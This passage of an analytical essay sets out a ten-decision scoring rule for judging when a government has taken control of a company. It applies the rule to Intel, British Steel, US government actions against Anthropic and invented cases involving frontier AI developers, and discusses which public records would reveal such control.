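3. **Mark each of the ten management decisions.** Give 0 if the company decides, 1 if the state can veto and 2 if the state directs.
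4. **Check dominance, exclusivity and duration.** Ask who would prevail if the company refused, what it can still settle alone, and when the power ends.
5. **Check whether the power is in force.** A government may only have threatened to use it, or a judge may have suspended it.

Reading the instrument matters most when the state acquires shares, because control is hard to judge from the percentage alone. During the financial crisis, the British government bought 43% of Lloyds Banking Group. Statisticians moved the bank to the public sector because of the large stake combined with the other requirements the government imposed, according to the ONS's *Statistical classification to the public sector* (2024).

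The government could control Anthropic with a stake close to zero percent. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines it seizing only the trust's share and the founders' share, which together elect the whole board. The government would then score 2 on all ten decisions, though a headline about two shares would make the seizure sound trivial.

Three rules keep the marks consistent:

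- Mark the power the state holds, even if it has never used it.
- If the state can appoint and dismiss the people who make a decision, give that decision a 2.
- Add an asterisk if the power covers only a small part of the business. A mark with an asterisk does not count towards the threshold.

A case provisionally counts as a takeover if the state directs at least five of the ten decisions, would win a dispute over them, and keeps that power for at least 30 days.

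### Four real cases

Intel and British Steel don't train frontier models, so some decisions need an equivalent. A training run corresponds to the main production process, a release to the product range, and model weights to the assets the business can't operate without.

| Decision | Intel stake | Pentagon dispute | Fable 5 order | British Steel from April 2025 | British Steel from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
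| Chief executive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Board | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Budget and capital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Training run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 1* | 1 | 2 |
| Rules of use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Customers | 0 | 1* | 1* | 1 | 2 |
| Model weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff | 0 | 0 | 1* | 2 | 2 |
| Profits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Decisions directed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
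| **Total score** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Dominant and exclusive? | No | No | Only over two models | Yes, on most matters | Yes |
| In force in early December 2026? | Yes | Yes, rehearing sought | No, withdrawn after 18 days | No, ownership replaced it | Yes |
| **Verdict** | No takeover | No takeover | No takeover | Takeover | Takeover |

Some of these marks are debatable. The Pentagon gets a 1 because it can stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Its ability to stop buying Claude itself adds nothing to the mark, since any customer can do that.

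The hardest mark to decide is the one for British Steel's board in 2025. The UK Parliament's emergency act let the minister require the company to appoint officers, and another part of the act counts directors as officers. But the act doesn't mention dismissing them, so a stricter reader might give a 1. The government would then have directed five decisions, which is still enough. The three 1s already in that column are based on the minister's power to forbid steps that would endanger the furnaces, such as paying out money the plant needed.

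### Three invented cases

Suppose three governments intervene at three frontier AI developers.

The first developer is subject to a **golden share** with no end date. It needs written consent to change its chief executive or directors, adopt a budget, start a large training run, release a model, change its rules of use, sign a major customer, move its weights or fill a sensitive post. It alone decides what to do with its profits.

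After a cyberattack, a minister appoints an administrator who replaces the chief executive and runs the second developer for 90 days. The directors keep their seats but can't overrule him, and the company can't pay a dividend without his signature.

**An indefinite closure.** A government orders the third developer to take every present and future model offline until further notice. At first it sets no terms for lifting the order. Later it lets the models run again, but only while the company follows the government's plans for its budget, training, releases, rules of use and customers. The company can't survive another closure, so it obeys for the next year, with the same chief executive in place.

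| Decision | Golden share | Administrator | Closure without terms | Closure lifted on terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Board | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget and capital | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Training run | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Release | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rules of use | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Customers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
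| Profits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Decisions directed** | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total score** | 9 | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| **Provisional verdict** | No takeover | Takeover | No takeover | Takeover |

A statistician might disagree about the golden share. In early 2020 many British train operators signed emergency agreements that stopped them from borrowing. They also needed permission to add staff, to cut staff by more than 5% or to lower fares below their earlier level. The ONS concluded that the public sector controlled them, partly because the government was bearing almost all the financial risk. Most of those restrictions were vetoes, and they gave the government firm control of general policy, which is what statisticians test. But the golden share in the invented case still wouldn't let a government choose a chief executive or order the training of a model.

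### Moving the threshold

Each column below changes one part of the rule. The first two and the fourth ignore duration.

| Case | Decisions directed | Five needed | Seven needed | Five, lasting 30 days | Five, including the chief executive | Five, lasting 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Pentagon dispute, Fable 5 | 0 | No | No | No | No | No |
| British Steel from April 2025 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
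| British Steel from July 2026 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, counting from April 2025 |
| Golden share | 0 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 90-day administrator | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Closure without terms | 0 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Closure lifted on terms | 5 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The three American cases fall short of every version of the threshold, so we can judge them without choosing one. The choice matters when a government does direct part of a company.

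Requiring seven decisions would exclude British Steel for the fifteen months when the minister could give orders and Jingye could not run the plant, which is a good reason to require five instead. But five is a low threshold that a government could reach with minor decisions, so a case with exactly five needs a closer look at which decisions they are.

Requiring power over the chief executive would change the verdict only in the example where the government lifts a closure on terms. The requirement has some merit, because a government that chooses the chief executive also influences decisions that nobody thought to write into the terms. But the company in this example would probably have to accept a new chief executive too if the government threatened another closure. Its chief executive keeps his job because the government hasn't asked for his removal. I would count power over the chief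 executive as very strong evidence, but not require it.

A minimum duration mainly affects when a forecaster can answer. British Steel would have qualified on 12 May 2025 under a 30-day rule and on 9 October under a 180-day rule. The longer rule would also exclude the administrator, whose term is 90 days. That is about as long as jhallard expects a model to stay near the frontier, so the administrator could cancel one generation of models and start another before his term ended. Thirty days is therefore the better minimum for an AI developer.

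The 180-day count should continue when a government replaces one legal power with another. If it restarted, British Steel would have stopped counting as state-controlled on the day the state took ownership, and would not have qualified again until January 2027.

### Why the total score misleads

The golden share scores 9 and the closure lifted on terms scores 10, but the powers behind these scores are very different. The government with the golden share can only veto decisions, while the government that lifted the closure decides what the company trains and sells. The total does not show this difference because two vetoes add up to the same number as one power to direct.

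The closure without terms scores only 2, less than the Fable 5 order, even though the owners have lost almost all their business. The score measures what the state can decide, not the owners' losses, so an arbitrator assessing compensation would need a different test.

A total also gives every decision the same weight. A government that directed a developer's rules of use, customers, model weights, staff and profits would score 10 from those five decisions. The owners could still elect the board, which would choose the chief executive and decide what to train next. That would be extremely intrusive regulation, but I would hesitate to call it a takeover. One could double the marks for the board and the chief executive, but the choice to double them would be a guess, and the result would look more exact than it is. It is better to publish all ten marks and let readers see where they come from.

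### How judgements go wrong

Dramatic words such as "nationalisation" can mislead people who judge a case by the word alone. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who wants the government to expropriate AI companies, recounts in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that many readers thought he was proposing to bail them out (Ackerman, 2026). Fortune (2026) wrote in June that the government had blacklisted Anthropic twice, referring to an exclusion from military purchasing and an export restriction, which have different marks in the table. People who rely on such a word usually fail at the first step because they can't name the instrument.

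Announcements can also mislead, because even a serious one is not yet a transfer. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Six months later no such agreement was public. On 11 May 2026 the UK government said that British Steel "could be back in Government hands" under powers it planned to put before Parliament, and the company changed owners more than two months later. Words such as "may", "could" and "will", or the lack of a start date for the power, suggest that a transfer has not happened yet. Until the power begins, every mark should stay at 0, or at whatever an earlier instrument justifies.

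The absence of a published order doesn't show that the government has done nothing. On the day the British Steel law passed, a government source confirmed that the business secretary had issued instructions but refused to describe them, according to City AM's *Reynolds issues guidance to British Steel after MPs back emergency law*. The act requires directions to be in writing but doesn't require ministers to publish them. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticised the law because ministers could use the powers without parliamentary scrutiny. An outsider could have assessed the powers from the text of the act that weekend, but couldn't have known how far the minister was using them. Hidden orders tend to show up as unexplained behaviour by the company, such as a cancelled release or an executive's sudden departure.

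Court challenges can make a score wrong in either direction. Counting Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic would have overstated the government's power after Judge Lin blocked the ban in March. In September, ABC News' headline *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) was accurate, but on its own it could have led readers to think the government had won everything. ETV Bharat reported that the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the separate California case. While a challenge is pending, it helps to score the case twice, once as the law stands and once as if the company had won. The Pentagon dispute goes from 1 to 0, which doesn't change the verdict, whereas the American steel mills in 1952 would have gone from nearly complete formal control to none.

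Finally, people confuse a parent company with its AI unit. A government that could direct SpaceX's rocket launches would still get a 0 for every decision at xAI. A government can also control a subsidiary but not its parent, as when Britain took over British Steel and left Jingye alone. In a corporate group, the ONS looks for the lowest level at which an entity has enough autonomy to make its own decisions. When it examined the charity that runs London's royal parks, it found that the charity's two trading subsidiaries lacked that autonomy and classified them with their parent.

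Judging state control of an AI unit means tracing each decision to whoever makes it. If Alphabet's chief executive approves Google DeepMind's budget, a state that directs him on that budget gets a 2 for the unit. The mistake of treating control of the parent company as control of the unit is easiest to spot when the evidence concerns a factory, contract or product that the unit doesn't have.

### Which records would show control

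| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | New owners, directors and chief executives, and major agreements | Informal pressure, companies with no listed securities |
| Official gazettes and published laws | The text and start date of a public power | Letters to a single company |
| Court dockets | Challenges, suspended orders, evidence from both sides | Sealed cases, companies that obey without suing |
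| Parliamentary answers and audits | How officials describe and use their powers | Recent events |
| Statistical classifications | An independent finding on control | Day-to-day management |

A company listed in the United States must report a change of control within four business days, on the same form that Intel used for its deal with the government. It also uses that form to report the departure of a director or chief executive. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a government that replaced Dario Amodei could hardly keep that secret for a week.

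Filings also help when control has not changed. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic described Trump's order to stop using its models, the Pentagon's designation and the June export restrictions in its prospectus, and warned that similar measures could follow. The harms it warned of in that passage were lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. These warnings are evidence that the government can hurt the company, but only weak evidence that the government runs it.

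Official gazettes are less complete. The US Federal Register publishes presidential orders of general application, but the commerce secretary was able to restrict Fable 5 with a private letter. Anthropic disclosed the letter the same evening. A company with more to lose from publicity might have switched off its models and blamed a technical fault.

Officials sometimes describe their powers more frankly in a routine answer than under hostile questioning. In April 2025 an MP asked whether the business secretary had talked to statisticians about reassessing British Steel's status. Sarah Jones, an energy minister, replied in writing on 12 May that the new act let the government "direct British Steel's board and workforce". But a year later a senior official told MPs that the government had not taken control. Statisticians' findings arrive late. The Office for National Statistics published its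 decision on British Steel on 20 June 2025, ten weeks after the control it described had begun.

### What classified orders would hide

American securities rules forbid companies to put classified information in their filings, so the most useful public record may omit the most important orders. Court records can also leave out important information. In 2008 Yahoo lost a secret case over a government demand for users' data, under threat of a fine of $250,000 a day. A censored ruling appeared in 2009 without the company's name, and the public learned of the threatened fine only in 2014.

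A government could use classified orders to copy a developer's weights, have a model trained for an intelligence agency or stop the company from serving certain customers. A few cleared employees might be the only people who knew. These powers might lead up to a complete takeover, which would be much harder to hide because investors, lenders and thousands of staff deal with the results of control over the chief executive, the board or the whole budget.

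Where secrecy is likely, a scorer should mark a decision "unknown" rather than 0. If *K* is the number of decisions the state is known to direct and *U* is the number of unknowns, the true number *D* lies in the range

*K* ≤ *D* ≤ *K* + *U*.

Suppose public records show that a government directs two of a developer's decisions, but not whether it directs four others. The total is then between two and six. A forecaster who requires seven can answer "no" immediately. One who requires five can't answer yet, and should first check the unknown decision that would be hardest to keep secret.
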